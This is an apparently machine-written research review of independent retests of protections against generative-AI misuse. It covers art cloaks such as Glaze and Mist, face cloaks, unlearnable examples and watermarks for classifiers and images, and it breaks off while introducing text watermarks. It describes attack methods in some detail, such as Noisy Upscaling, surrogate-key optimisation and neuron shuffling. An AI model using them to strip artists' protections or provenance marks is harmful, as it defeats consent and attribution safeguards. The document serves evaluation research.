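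Researchers report that their protection helped in 108 of the 118 studies, had mixed effects in nine, and made things worse in one. Liu and colleagues attribute this success rate largely to weak tests.

Here too, the number of adaptive tests depends on the rule for counting them. Liu and colleagues rated 48 studies (41%) as low concern for "adaptive or robustness" testing. Only 11 studies (9%) let the attacker send several queries and adjust each one to the previous answers. Another 51 allowed a single query. The counts of 48 and 11 measure somewhat different things, because an attacker who plants a document designed to defeat a known filter is adaptive in the strict sense without sending any follow-up queries. The categories are also hard to apply. Two trained annotators coded each study, and before discussion they disagreed in 17% of cases about how adaptive the attacker's queries were.

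To show why follow-up queries matter, Liu and colleagues protected a system with a filter that blocks any run of eight words copied from a source document. The filter eliminated long verbatim copying. But on one model, Qwen3-8B, an attacker who based each query on the previous answers recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one query and 48.3% after three. Some of that increase may come simply from asking more often. Still, a study that allowed only one query would have reported the filter as a near-complete success.

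Weak testing probably doesn't fully explain the 108 successes. The 47 studies on planted documents, hijacked instructions and source attribution had the strongest record on adaptive testing, with about half rated as low concern, yet at least 94% of the 47 also report improvement. Improvement is also a low bar, since seven of the eight studies that measured copied wording report it, even though adaptive attackers recovered protected information in three of the eight.

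### Why don't researchers run them more often?

The explanation with the best evidence is that researchers usually test their own work. Liu and colleagues had some concern about independence in 109 of their 118 studies, because developers nearly always tested their own protection against attacks they had implemented themselves. This shows that self-testing is widespread, but not that it causes weak tests. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence of that. They retested defences for image classifiers and found that the developers' own adaptive attacks had been too weak.

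Research tradition also seems to matter. Liu and colleagues suggest that studies of planted documents do better on adaptive testing because they grew out of adversarial machine learning, where such tests are expected. About 51% of the studies in that group got the low-concern rating, compared with about 34% of the rest. Research tradition may also explain the gap in Zhang and colleagues' tables between provenance methods (81% on the broad count) and unlearnable examples (29%), since watermark developers have always had to consider that someone might try to remove the watermark. Both comparisons are correlations, and the groups differ in many other ways.

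There is some evidence that adaptive attacks are rare because of the computing they need, but less than one might expect. VOID's adaptive attack needed nearly all the memory of a large data-centre processor, which many university groups would struggle to get. But Qiu and colleagues' main comparison covered 24 earlier protections, six kinds of misuse and five datasets, or 720 combinations, so another two hours for an adaptive attack would add little. For a team that can run such a comparison, the scarcer resource is probably the time of someone who can work out a separate attack for each scheme, though neither survey measured that time.

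Closed tools could prevent outsiders from testing a protection, but the text studies show little sign of this. Liu and colleagues found no text study that raised high concern about the availability of code and other materials. It is unclear whether closed tools are a problem for image protections, because Zhang and colleagues' tables don't show whether a tool's code is public.

Publication incentives are the most speculative cause. A paper about a broken protection is presumably harder to publish than one about a working protection, which gives developers a reason not to test their own too thoroughly. We would expect the 92% success rate if that were true, but also if most protections were merely better than nothing. Peer review can't be the only filter, since 88 of Liu and colleagues' 118 studies were preprints. Researchers could still be leaving their failures unpublished, but those wouldn't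 show up in a survey of published studies.

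## What happened when image protections were retested?

Most published evidence for image protections comes from their developers, so a retest by outsiders is a valuable check. In the most thorough retest, which concerned art, Hönig and colleagues tested three tools with over a million downloads (Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth) on work by the same artists, with the same model and the same kind of judges.

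### Three art protections under the same conditions

In this test, all three tools had to stop someone from fine-tuning a model on an artist's pictures and then generating new pictures in that style. Glaze picks a different style, makes a copy of each picture in it, and moves the picture's latent toward the latent of the copy. If $x$ is the picture, $x'$ the restyled copy and $E$ the encoder, Glaze looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

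$$\min_{\delta}\; \|E(x+\delta)-E(x')\|_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x)-p,\;0\big).$$

The second term penalises visible change beyond a budget $p$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The version of Mist in this test works similarly but moves every picture toward one fixed, unrelated image. Anti-DreamBooth, designed for photos of people, targets the denoiser. It alternates between fine-tuning the protector's surrogate on the pictures and altering the pictures to increase that surrogate's error.

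Hönig and colleagues protected 18 pictures by each of ten artists. They ran Glaze 1.1.1 at its strongest setting and gave the other two tools a budget of 8/255. Then they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures, either with no countermeasure or with one of four:

- random noise added to the pictures
- DiffPure, an existing purifier that adds noise and has a diffusion model remove it
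- Noisy Upscaling, which adds noise and then runs a model that enlarges pictures
- IMPRESS++, an extension of the IMPRESS purifier that needs access to the inside of the model

Three tools and five treatments make fifteen scenarios. For each one, the fine-tuned models generated pictures from ten prompts, such as "a golden apple" and "a village in a thunderstorm".

People recruited online then compared pairs of pictures. One came from a model fine-tuned on protected art and the other from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected art. Five annotators judged each pair, choosing the picture with higher quality and, separately, the one closer to the artist's style. For each artist, the success rate of the imitation is

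$$s = \frac{1}{10\cdot 5}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{\text{annotators}} \mathbb{1}[\text{prefers the picture based on protected art}].$$

A rate near 0% means the protection works, and 50% means protected art is as useful to an imitator as unprotected art. The table gives the average over the ten artists, with quality before the slash and style after it.

| Countermeasure | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
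|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% / 21.8% | 22.2% / 30.8% | 9.0% / 19.4% |
| Random noise | 20.6% / 31.2% | 29.6% / 35.4% | 21.0% / 35.4% |
| IMPRESS++ | 32.2% / 28.6% | 35.4% / 27.8% | 37.4% / 31.6% |
| DiffPure | 26.6% / 31.0% | 32.0% / 37.6% | 35.8% / 37.4% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 45.0% / 44.0% | 39.4% / 41.6% | 42.8% / 44.2% |
| Best of the four | 56.6% / 52.4% | 56.6% / 51.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% |

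Noisy Upscaling removed most of the effect of all three tools. It took 217 seconds per picture, or about 65 minutes for an artist's 18 pictures. Glaze took about four minutes to protect each picture, though on a different processor, so removing the protection took roughly as long as adding it.

The tools' ranking also changed. With no countermeasure, Glaze was the weakest of the three on both questions. After Noisy Upscaling, it was the strongest on both, though only by a few points. Someone who chose a tool from the first row would have picked Mist, which lost far more of its protection than Glaze did.

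### How much do the success rates show?

Careless annotators who click at random would pick each picture half the time, pushing every rate toward 50%. If a share $q$ of the votes were random, even a perfect protection would score $q/2$. Mist scored 9.0% on quality with no countermeasure, so $q$ can't be more than 18%. If 18% of the votes were also random after Noisy Upscaling, Mist's 42.8% would correspond to about 41% among attentive annotators, so carelessness explains almost none of the increase.

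The rates for Noisy Upscaling are still below 50%. Each rate is based on 500 votes, so chance would typically shift it by about two points if the votes were independent. Glaze's 39.4% on quality is much further from 50%, which suggests that some protection remained. Damage from the countermeasure probably doesn't explain the gap, because when annotators compared unprotected artworks with copies that had gone through Noisy Upscaling, they preferred the copies 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style.

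I would put less weight on the last row. Hönig and colleagues conclude from it that imitators who try all four countermeasures do at least as well as with unprotected art. But they used the same votes to pick the best of four pictures and to score it. If all four were as good as the baseline and every vote were a coin toss, this procedure would give about 72%, so a rate of 51% to 62% doesn't show that the imitations were equally good. A forger can try several methods and keep the best picture whether or not the art is protected, but the baseline had only one try.

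Results also varied widely between artists. After Noisy Upscaling, the quality rate against Glaze was 12% for one contemporary artist and 56% for Edward Hopper. Hönig and colleagues found that countermeasures worked least well for artists whom the model imitated badly even from unprotected art. These artists' apparent protection may come from the model's limitations, and a better model could remove it.

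Most of the countermeasures that Hönig and colleagues call simple adaptive attacks are closer to generic ones. Random noise and DiffPure don't use any knowledge of how the tools work. Noisy Upscaling is harder to classify because it builds on a test by Glaze's developers but doesn't exploit anything specific to Glaze, and it worked on all three tools. The developers had reported that Glaze withstood JPEG compression followed by upscaling. Hönig and colleagues saw that the upscaler magnified compression flaws, so they replaced the compression with noise. IMPRESS++ is the most adaptive of the four because it includes a step aimed at protections that target the encoder. But it was less effective than Noisy Upscaling in every comparison, and on Glaze it lowered the style rate below the rate with no countermeasure.

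The original claims about which manipulations the protections could withstand failed on retesting. Mist's developers had claimed robustness to DiffPure after testing it only with an old, low-resolution model, and both Mist's and Glaze's developers had claimed robustness to upscaling. Small changes to those manipulations defeated the protections. Forgers didn't have to wait for better technology, because all the components already existed when the tools came out.

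### An ordinary fine-tuning script weakened Glaze

Glaze did worse in the retest than its developers had reported, even with no countermeasure. In the developers' study, artists judged that 4% of imitations based on unprotected art failed and 6% of those based on protected art succeeded. A judge comparing the two should prefer the imitation based on protected art only if it succeeded or the other failed, so Hönig and colleagues calculate that this should have happened in at most 6% + 4% = 10% of comparisons. In their test, it happened in 22.2% of comparisons for quality and 30.8% for style.

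They attribute most of this difference to the fine-tuning script. They used a standard script from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and chose it without regard to any protection. The original script, which they got from Glaze's developers, used a different library and different training settings. It also used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper reported version 2.1. On one artist's work, fine-tuning on Glaze-protected pictures produced a spoiled style with the developers' script and a much better imitation with the standard one.

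The developers' script also imitated that artist poorly from unprotected pictures. A weak script makes a protection look stronger if the test only measures whether the imitation succeeded. The paired comparison largely avoids this problem because the unprotected baseline uses the same script, so a better script also improves the baseline.

It is less clear why the script affects Glaze so much. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 share the encoder that Glaze targets, so a protected picture should have the same misleading latent in both. The difference must arise later, in how the denoiser learns from that latent. This suggests that an encoder perturbation can transfer perfectly to another model and still fail to protect the picture, because the protector controls the latent but not the training.

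The 10% limit isn't an exact prediction because it combines artists' yes-or-no answers with lay people's choices between two pictures. Some of the gap may come from these differences in judges and questions. But an imitator who picks another common script isn't attacking the protection, so the failure is in the choice of target, and it was found without an adaptive attack.

### Replies from Glaze's developers, and later versions

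Glaze's developers had already disputed the IMPRESS team's retest, objecting to its automated metrics and its poor results on contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues designed their study to answer both objections. They used human judges throughout and found that Noisy Upscaling had similar success rates for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%).

That second answer is less complete than it looks, because the two figures average over all three tools. For Glaze alone, the artist-by-artist results work out to 43% for historical artists and 38% for contemporary ones. With five artists in each group, that five-point gap could easily be chance. But it is in the direction Glaze's developers had suggested, and the tool is mainly meant to protect contemporary artists.

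The developers used artists as judges in their own study and have argued that people recruited on platforms such as Mechanical Turk may lack artistic expertise. Hönig and colleagues agree that artists would have been ideal, but most artists they approached were reluctant to take part in a study that exposes weaknesses in protective tools. A few did say that the imitations of their own styles worked. Hönig and colleagues also argue that lay people are relevant judges because they may buy the art, so imitations that satisfy them could reduce an artist's sales.

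Both sides have a point because they are measuring different harms. The customer's judgment matters if the worry is that customers will settle for a cheap imitation, but an expert's judgment matters more if the worry is that a gallery or another professional will mistake the imitation for the artist's work. Glaze could still offer some protection against that mistake even if lay people see little difference. A study in which both groups judged the same pictures would show how much their judgments differ.

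Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2 came out after the user study had ended. Hönig and colleagues checked them by looking at results for one contemporary artist, who draws in a cartoon style. Both versions visibly changed the pictures, Glaze 2.0 more noticeably than before, but Noisy Upscaling still allowed close imitation. This is much weaker evidence than the original study because it covers only one artist and includes no votes. But according to Glaze's release notes, smooth styles like this one were supposed to see particular improvement.

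After Hönig and colleagues disclosed their results, Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which targets these specific attacks. Hönig and colleagues accept that it protects against the attacks, but they report no measurements for it. However, they point out that pictures protected with earlier versions remain exposed. They also argue that someone could design a new attack for 2.1, which is a prediction, but a reasonable one given the history of adversarial examples.

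Glaze is also harder to test independently than the other two tools. Its developers declined to share the code, so Hönig and colleagues had to use the public Windows program, which offers only three strength settings. They couldn't match its perturbation budget to the 8/255 they used for the other tools, and could say only that Glaze's changes looked no more visible than the other tools' changes.

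### Face cloaks that new models ignored

An earlier retest of face cloaks led to similar conclusions. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who argued that a photo can't be protected again once it is posted, also ran experiments on Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey. Both are meant to corrupt a recognition service's collection of labelled photos. If the service holds only cloaked photos of someone, it should fail to recognise that person in a new, unaltered photo, such as one from a security camera.

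The experiments used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity cloaked all of their pictures that the service had collected, and the service then tried to name that person in unaltered pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues repeated this for 20 people and measured the service's error rate. The cloaks worked against a standard recognition model called WebFace, with an error rate of 55% to 77%, compared with 8% for people who used no cloak.

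The next test was an adaptive attack. The attacker ran the public cloaking tools on photos of half the people in the collection and fine-tuned WebFace to recognise cloaked and clean photos of a person as the same identity. Afterward, the model made no more errors on people who cloaked their photos than on everyone else. The attacker only needed to run the tools, not see their code, and any tool for the general public has to let people run it. The same access was enough to train a detector that identified cloaked photos of new people with 99.8% precision and recall, so a service could discard those photos and keep any clean ones.

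This kind of training is easier than the adversarial training used to defend classifiers, where the attacker can compute new perturbations against each new version of the model. A cloaked photo's perturbation is fixed, so the model only has to learn to ignore that one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that cloaks might resist the attack if each user's tool had its own secret randomness. Neither Fawkes nor LowKey had this, and the researchers consider designing such a cloak an open problem.

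The other attack was generic. The service did nothing about cloaks and simply switched to a different recognition model.

| Cloak | Release | Models it misled | Models it failed to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | WebFace, its surrogate | All the others |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | Celeb1M, its surrogate (100% errors), and older models such as FaceNet, VGG-Face and ArcFace | MagFace and a fine-tuned CLIP |
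| LowKey | January 2021 | All the standard face models, including MagFace | A fine-tuned CLIP |

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues present this as evidence that a service can wait for technology to improve. In the first row, though, a service had no need to wait, because Fawkes 0.3 didn't transfer even to models that were several years old. The other rows involve very little waiting. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before the version of Fawkes it defeated, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey.

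A separate test on ordinary photos gives better evidence about whether waiting for newer models defeats a protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed perturbations against a group of leading image classifiers from around 2015, then tried them on later models. The perturbations worked well on models from the same period but had almost no effect on the latest ones.

Updating the tool doesn't protect people who already posted photos cloaked with an older version. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues simulated someone who had cloaked half their photos with Fawkes 0.3 and the other half with 1.0. The Celeb1M model had failed every time against version 1.0, but its error rate on this mix was only 6%, because it could match new photos to the weakly protected half. Even a single unprotected photo greatly reduced the protection. If someone's face was online before cloaks existed, a service could collect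 only those older photos and ignore everything posted since.

The service can also gain robustness without losing accuracy by using its most accurate model by default and a robust one only when the first model's confidence is low. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues set this up so that fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures needed both models, and the combination was as accurate as MagFace alone.

The experiments provide limited evidence about real services. The celebrity photos were already cropped and aligned, only one person used a cloak at a time, and the researchers had adapted CLIP for face recognition, although no face-recognition service was known to be based on it. These conditions may have made recognition easier. But the central claim for a cloak is that it works on models its user can't inspect, and that claim failed for both tools when the target model differed enough from the surrogate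 models used to make the cloak.

### Unlearnable examples under a different training method

Retests of unlearnable examples have followed a similar pattern. Adversarial training defeated the original noise. This was a generic attack, since researchers had developed the method years earlier to defend classifiers. The claim failed because it relied on an unstated assumption that whoever scrapes the images will train on them in the ordinary way.

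Like Glaze 2.1, Fu and colleagues' replacement noise was a response to a known attack. It does not protect images already released with the original noise. Hönig and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of unlearnable examples.

Unlike most people removing a watermark, a scraper can also check whether an attack has worked, by testing the trained model on a few clean photos. A scraper can therefore try several training methods and keep the best one, without knowing which protection the images carry. The main obstacle is that adversarial training usually takes more computing time and often reduces accuracy on clean images, so a protection that forces a scraper to use it still has some effect even if the model learns.

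### LightShed: learning to recognise a protection from its own tool

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) is an attack on several art protection tools, including Glaze and Nightshade. It uses the same kind of access as the adaptive attack on face cloaks. Nightshade is meant both to hide an artist's style and to corrupt any model that trains on the pictures by making it associate the style with unrelated concepts. According to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times.

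LightShed starts from the fact that anyone can run these tools on their own pictures and compare the results with the originals. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the next steps. A neural network learns to ignore a picture's content and reproduce only the perturbation, $\hat\delta$. If $\hat\delta$ contains enough information, as measured by its entropy $H(\hat\delta)$, LightShed classifies the picture as protected and subtracts the perturbation:

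$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta \qquad \text{if } H(\hat\delta) > \tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. This works because the perturbations are more regular than the pictures they protect. The 2025 paper therefore explores protections with less regular perturbations, which should be harder for a network to learn.

In tests by Foerster and colleagues, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade-protected pictures and raised no false alarms on unprotected ones. They also report that it removed the perturbations effectively and that a single model could recognise perturbations made by different tools. The attack is adaptive in the strict sense, because it learns from the output of the tools it is meant to defeat. Most of the work only has to be done once, since a network trained on one person's pictures can clean everyone else's.

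A company that can detect Nightshade but not remove it may leave the protected pictures out of its training data. That would prevent Nightshade from damaging the company's models, but it would also keep the artists' work out of them, which is what many artists want. An artist who wants to avoid imitation is worse off only if removal works too.

Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of LightShed's developers, described the work as "a chance to co-evolve defenses". This seems to conflict with the view of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues that protectors can't win an arms race, but the two views partly concern different pictures. Better tools can protect art that hasn't been released yet, which could be useful because an artist's style may change. They can't protect pictures already released, and older photos are usually enough to recognize someone because faces change little.

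### Independent retests in 2026

By 2026, attackers no longer needed a network trained on a particular protection tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* used ordinary image editors with a short prompt to remove noise, and compared them with LightShed, Noisy Upscaling and a specialised attack called INSIGHT. EditorClean, described earlier, is similar but needed fine-tuning. All the art comparisons used Mist.

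One was a small user study with pictures of cats. For each set of five protected cat pictures, the researchers had Stable Diffusion learn a new word for what the set showed and then generate more pictures from that word. Participants compared the results with pictures generated from unprotected sets. They preferred the unprotected version to LightShed's in more than 85% of pairs, and the researchers conclude that LightShed failed to remove Mist. When judging how well the pictures showed a cat, participants preferred those cleaned with GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, even to the unprotected version in more than 80% of pairs.

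The conclusion about LightShed is doubtful, because the study found no significant difference between the unprotected version and Mist with no countermeasure. A poor result for LightShed therefore can't show that it left Mist's protection in place. LightShed may instead have damaged the pictures. The study was also small, with about 20 pairs for each treatment, so it could have missed a moderate effect of Mist. The result for GPT-4o shows that the model improved the pictures beyond their original quality, which is different from removing a perturbation.

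Noisy Upscaling did worse here than in the study by Hönig and colleagues. People preferred the unprotected version for detail and overall realism. The two studies used different pictures, training methods and questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that an attack's success, like a protection's, can depend on the test conditions.

The comparison with INSIGHT used 19 Mist-protected paintings by Van Gogh. INSIGHT, a specialised attack, uses a photograph of each protected picture as a guide to what people see in it. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the cleaned paintings and used CLIP to classify the style of the outputs.

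| Treatment | Van Gogh ranked first | Van Gogh in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Mist, no countermeasure | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| INSIGHT | 0.7% | 48.2% |
| FLUX, a general image model | 4.1% | 74.6% |

The researchers cite the 74.6% as evidence that FLUX made Mist ineffective. By the stricter measure, the model produced a recognisable Van Gogh only 4.1% of the time, which could suggest that Mist still worked. The comparison can't settle this because it includes no figure for unprotected paintings. If a model fine-tuned on those also reached only about 4%, Mist would have lost all its effect, but if it reached 60%, most of the effect would remain.

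The evidence is clearer for UnGANable, a cloak meant to prevent face manipulation by disrupting the step in which the attacker's model first reconstructs the face. The researchers began with AI-generated faces that UnGANable had successfully protected, so none of the reconstructions matched the original identity. After generic cleaning with Stable Diffusion 3, 77.8% matched with the best of eight prompts, and 69% matched on average. A simple blur, which UnGANable's developers had included in their own tests, restored the match for 63%. Neither method used any knowledge of the cloak, so the robustness claim failed against routine processing. VOID has already passed a harder test, an adaptive attack built by its own developers, but it has not yet passed one run by outsiders.

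## What happened when watermarks were retested?

Outsiders who retested watermarks removed most of them, even though the watermarks used secret keys. Some attackers needed to know the scheme's full design, while others needed only the marked image.

### Eleven watermarks in classifiers

A company may want to prove that a competitor is running a stolen copy of its image classifier. It can train the classifier to give unusual answers to a secret set of key images, such as labelling a certain abstract picture "airplane". A classifier that someone else trained is unlikely to give the same answers. The company can therefore send the key images to a suspect model and measure the share that get the chosen answer, which is called the recall.

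In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) tested eleven trigger set-based schemes on five datasets, for a total of 55 marked models. They assumed an attacker who had stolen the model and held half of a test set, but had neither the key images nor the original training data.

The retest began with six existing attacks, in which the attacker knew that the model carried a watermark but not which kind. In four of them, the attacker hides the owner's mark by fine-tuning the model on other images, training a new model on its answers, deleting some of its parameters, or detecting key images and answering them at random. The other two support a false claim of ownership. All six already existed when the watermarking schemes were published, but ten of the eleven original papers had tried three or fewer.

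Every scheme failed against at least two of the six attacks. About half failed against an attack that their developers had already run, apparently in a weaker form.

Lee and colleagues then tested an attacker who also knew how the scheme makes its key images. This attacker trained a network to imitate these images and used the imitations to make the model forget the real ones. On CIFAR-10, for a scheme that takes its key images from an unrelated subject, ordinary fine-tuning left recall at 99.1%, but the adaptive version reduced it to 17.3%. Adaptive attacks broke all eleven schemes.

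Knowing the scheme didn't always help the attacker. One scheme draws extra content onto its key images. On a dataset of traffic signs, ordinary fine-tuning reduced its recall to 0.4%, but the adaptive attack reduced it only to 54% because the attacker's network was bad at imitating that kind of key image.

Lee and colleagues counted a scheme as broken if an attack succeeded on any dataset. An attack succeeded if recall fell below 80% and the model lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy. For spotting key images, they used a detection accuracy of 85% instead. Three of the eleven schemes withstood every attack on both TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100, the datasets with the most classes, where removal attacks tended to damage the stolen model too much.

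The 80% threshold also favours the attacker. If a model without the watermark matches 10% of the key images by chance, a recall of 60% is still strong evidence of theft. Ordinary fine-tuning defeated 36 of the 55 models at a threshold of 80%, but only 19 at 10%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the right threshold is hard to set.

### A second retest with measured thresholds

In *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often unmarked models gave the agreed answers, then set each scheme's threshold so that about 5% of unmarked models would pass by chance. On CIFAR-10, the threshold was 15% for a scheme that uses abstract pictures and 49% for one that adds noise to its key images.

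These thresholds would change some of the earlier conclusions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the abstract-picture scheme still had a recall of 60% on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues count that as a broken watermark, but it is four times the measured threshold. The two studies used different networks, so the threshold may not apply exactly.

The two groups disagree even more about a scheme that trains the model to process key images and normal images in similar ways. Lee and colleagues measured a recall of 15.5% on CIFAR-10 before any attack and considered that too low to prove ownership. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues set its threshold at 5% and found the scheme among the hardest to remove.

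The second study also covered eleven schemes, including some that store a message in the model's parameters instead of its answers. The attacker knew which scheme the owner had used but not the key or the settings, and both sides could choose the settings that suited them best. None of the schemes was robust. The attacker's copied model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and at most three on ImageNet. No single attack removed every watermark, but Lukas, Jiang and colleagues report that combinations of attacks did.

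Knowing how a scheme works can help an attacker a lot. DeepSigns, for example, hides a message in the activity of neurons in one of the model's inner layers. The order of those neurons doesn't affect the model's answers, so an attacker can shuffle them to scramble the message without reducing the model's accuracy. Shuffling takes almost no computation. This attack worked on none of the other schemes, so a standard set of attacks could easily have left it out.

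Other attacks needed far more data and time. To copy an ImageNet classifier from its answers, the attacker needed at least 500,000 images. The fastest method took about a quarter of the 100 hours needed to train a model from scratch. Someone with those resources might still prefer to copy the model, but they would save less time than the claim "no scheme is robust" suggests.

### WAVES: 26 attacks on three image watermarks

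For watermarks in images, *WAVES* (2024) is a benchmark that runs the same attacks on different schemes. It tested three:

- Tree-Ring puts a pattern into the random noise from which a diffusion model generates a picture. The detector runs the generation backward to recover the noise.
- Stable Signature fine-tunes the model's decoder so that every picture it produces carries a message.
- StegaStamp adds a message to a finished picture.

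The 26 attacks fall into three families. Twelve are distortions such as rotation, blur and compression. Six regenerate the picture, using a generative model to encode it or add noise to it and then reconstruct it. The other eight are adversarial attacks, in which the attacker computes a small perturbation to mislead a detector. None of the attackers knew the watermarking algorithm, although one had the same public encoder as the image generator.

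An attack that ruins the image is of little use, so WAVES measures both the detection rate, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the damage to image quality. It scales each of eight quality metrics so that the 10th percentile of all attacked images scores 0.1 and the 90th scores 0.9, then combines them into one damage score. The table gives the average detection rate over all tested strengths of each attack, with average damage in brackets.

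| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 37.5% (0.65) | 59.4% (0.65) | 35.7% (0.62) |
| Regeneration with a diffusion model | 61.2% (0.32) | 0.1% (0.30) | 94.3% (0.33) |
| Perturbation against the generator's own encoder | 44.8% (0.25) | 99.8% (0.25) | 100% (0.23) |
| Surrogate detector, trained on marked and unmarked outputs | 49.9% (0.15) | 99.9% (0.10) | 100% (0.10) |
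| Surrogate detector, trained on marked outputs and real photos | 100% (0.05) | 99.8% (0.09) | 100% (0.11) |

Each scheme has a different weakness. Regeneration erased Stable Signature because the new picture came from a decoder that doesn't embed the message. Perturbations hardly affected Stable Signature but worked well on Tree-Ring, whose detector relies on the latent that they disturb. StegaStamp, which was trained to survive printing and photographing, was the most robust overall, but it can leave visible flaws.

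The scoring can also change which attack looks strongest. WAVES ranks attacks first by how little they damage images when reducing detection to 95%. On StegaStamp, regeneration tied for first place with a damage score of 0.33 at that threshold, compared with 0.42 for rotation. But regeneration never reduced detection to 70% at any tested strength, while rotation did so with a damage score of 0.50. An attacker who needs to reduce detection that far would therefore choose rotation. The damage scores also depend on which attacks are in the benchmark, because they are based on percentiles computed from the attacked images.

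### An attack that could remove marks but not add them

The attacker builds the surrogate detector in the table by collecting marked and unmarked pictures and training a classifier to tell them apart. The attacker then computes a perturbation that changes the classifier's output. In principle, this method should be able to hide a real watermark or make a clean picture look marked.

On Tree-Ring, the attack removed watermarks but failed to add them to clean pictures. *WAVES* examined the latents and found that the attack had disturbed the whole latent without locating the watermark. Such general damage is enough to make a watermark unreadable, but forging one requires producing the right pattern.

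The attack's success also depended on the pictures used to train the surrogate. A company that marks all its outputs leaves no unmarked ones to collect, so the researchers tried using real photos as the unmarked examples. The attack then failed completely, probably because the surrogate had learned to tell photos from generated pictures. In another version, the attacker used only marked pictures from two users with different messages. This removed Tree-Ring marks about as well as the first version, but was much less reliable at making one user's picture look like the other's. The detector often attributed the picture to someone else.

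None of these surrogates worked against Stable Signature or StegaStamp. Some classified pictures very accurately, but they probably relied on different features than the real detector does.

### Practising on a surrogate key

WAVES doesn't show what happens when the attacker knows the watermarking algorithm. *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* (Lukas, Diaa and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who knows the algorithm and has a weaker, public image generator, but not the secret key.

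Anyone who knows the algorithm can create a key of their own. The attacker marks pictures from the public generator with this surrogate key and uses them for practice, since both the key and the message are known. The attack itself is an image-processing step $A$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The attacker looks for parameters that solve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{k'}\Big[\,p\big(A_\theta(x),\,k'\big) + Q\big(A_\theta(x),\,x\big)\Big].$$

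Here $x$ is a picture marked with the surrogate key $k'$. The first term, $p$, is the p-value from the watermark test, which is high when the extracted message could easily match by chance. The second, $Q$, measures how similar the picture still looks. If the result works for surrogate keys in general, it should also work for the owner's key, which the attacker has never seen.

In the experiments, the owner used Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the attacker used version 1.1. One kind of attack added a small perturbation to each picture, and the other passed the picture through a fine-tuned encoder and decoder. The table shows the best attack on each scheme, with detection at a false-positive rate of 1%.

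| Watermark | Best attack | Detection after the attack | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | Perturbation of up to 2/255 | 5.2% | 0.032 |
| WDM | Encoder and decoder | 2.0% | 0.056 |
| DWT | Encoder and decoder | 0.8% | 0.077 |
| DWT-SVD | Encoder and decoder | 1.9% | 0.075 |
| RivaGAN | Encoder and decoder | 6.3% | 0.073 |

Preparing an attack took less than an hour on one processor. Without the optimisation, the same encoder and decoder failed against every scheme except DWT.

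The attack needed only one surrogate key. Lukas, Diaa and colleagues consider this a design flaw, since it suggests that the choice of key makes little difference to where the watermark is. If keys were random enough, practising on one would help little against another. WDM and RivaGAN seem to be closer to this, as perturbations of up to 10/255 didn't remove their watermarks.

The researchers found that only adaptive attacks evaded detection while preserving the picture. But they tried only basic non-adaptive attacks, such as blurring, cropping and compression. WAVES later used a diffusion model to remove Stable Signature almost completely, without any knowledge of the scheme, so the finding doesn't extend to every non-adaptive attack.

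Lukas, Diaa and colleagues also describe several limits. The attack requires a published algorithm and a public generator similar enough to the owner's. A company that keeps its algorithm secret prevents this kind of attack until the details leak. The attacker can't check whether the attack still works against the owner's key, and the researchers tested only one pair of generators. For WDM, they tested a substitute that adds the watermark to finished pictures, because the original scheme requires retraining the whole generator, which was too expensive.

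### Attackers with only the image, or with the detector's answers

The UnMarker attack needs neither a key nor a surrogate detector, because it compares the altered picture only with the marked one. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) describes two stages in UnMarker, each for a different kind of watermark. One stage targets watermarks that sit mainly in fine detail, and changes the strength of the picture's spatial frequencies as much as possible. The other targets watermarks that are part of broad, smooth areas, such as StegaStamp. It alters groups of neighbouring pixels together, because changing pixels one by one would fail or leave visible flaws.

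UnMarker's generality has drawbacks. According to *DeMark* (2026), it noticeably lowers image quality and can take five minutes per picture. *DeMark* proposes a competing attack, so its developers have a reason to stress these drawbacks.

A different attacker uses the detector's output to guide each change to the picture. Watermarking researchers called this an oracle attack, and *SurFree* (2020) traces the idea to work from 1997. *VideoMarkBench* (2025), a benchmark for video watermarks, separates detectors that return a score from those that return only yes or no. A score makes the attack easier because it shows whether a change helped even when the yes-or-no result stays the same. The attacker can remove a watermark by lowering the score or forge one by raising it.

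### Watermarks in text

A common way to mark text is to bias a language model's choice of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model slightly favours green. The detector counts the green tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green and a text has $T$ tokens, of which $G$ are green, the test statistic is

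$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}} .$$

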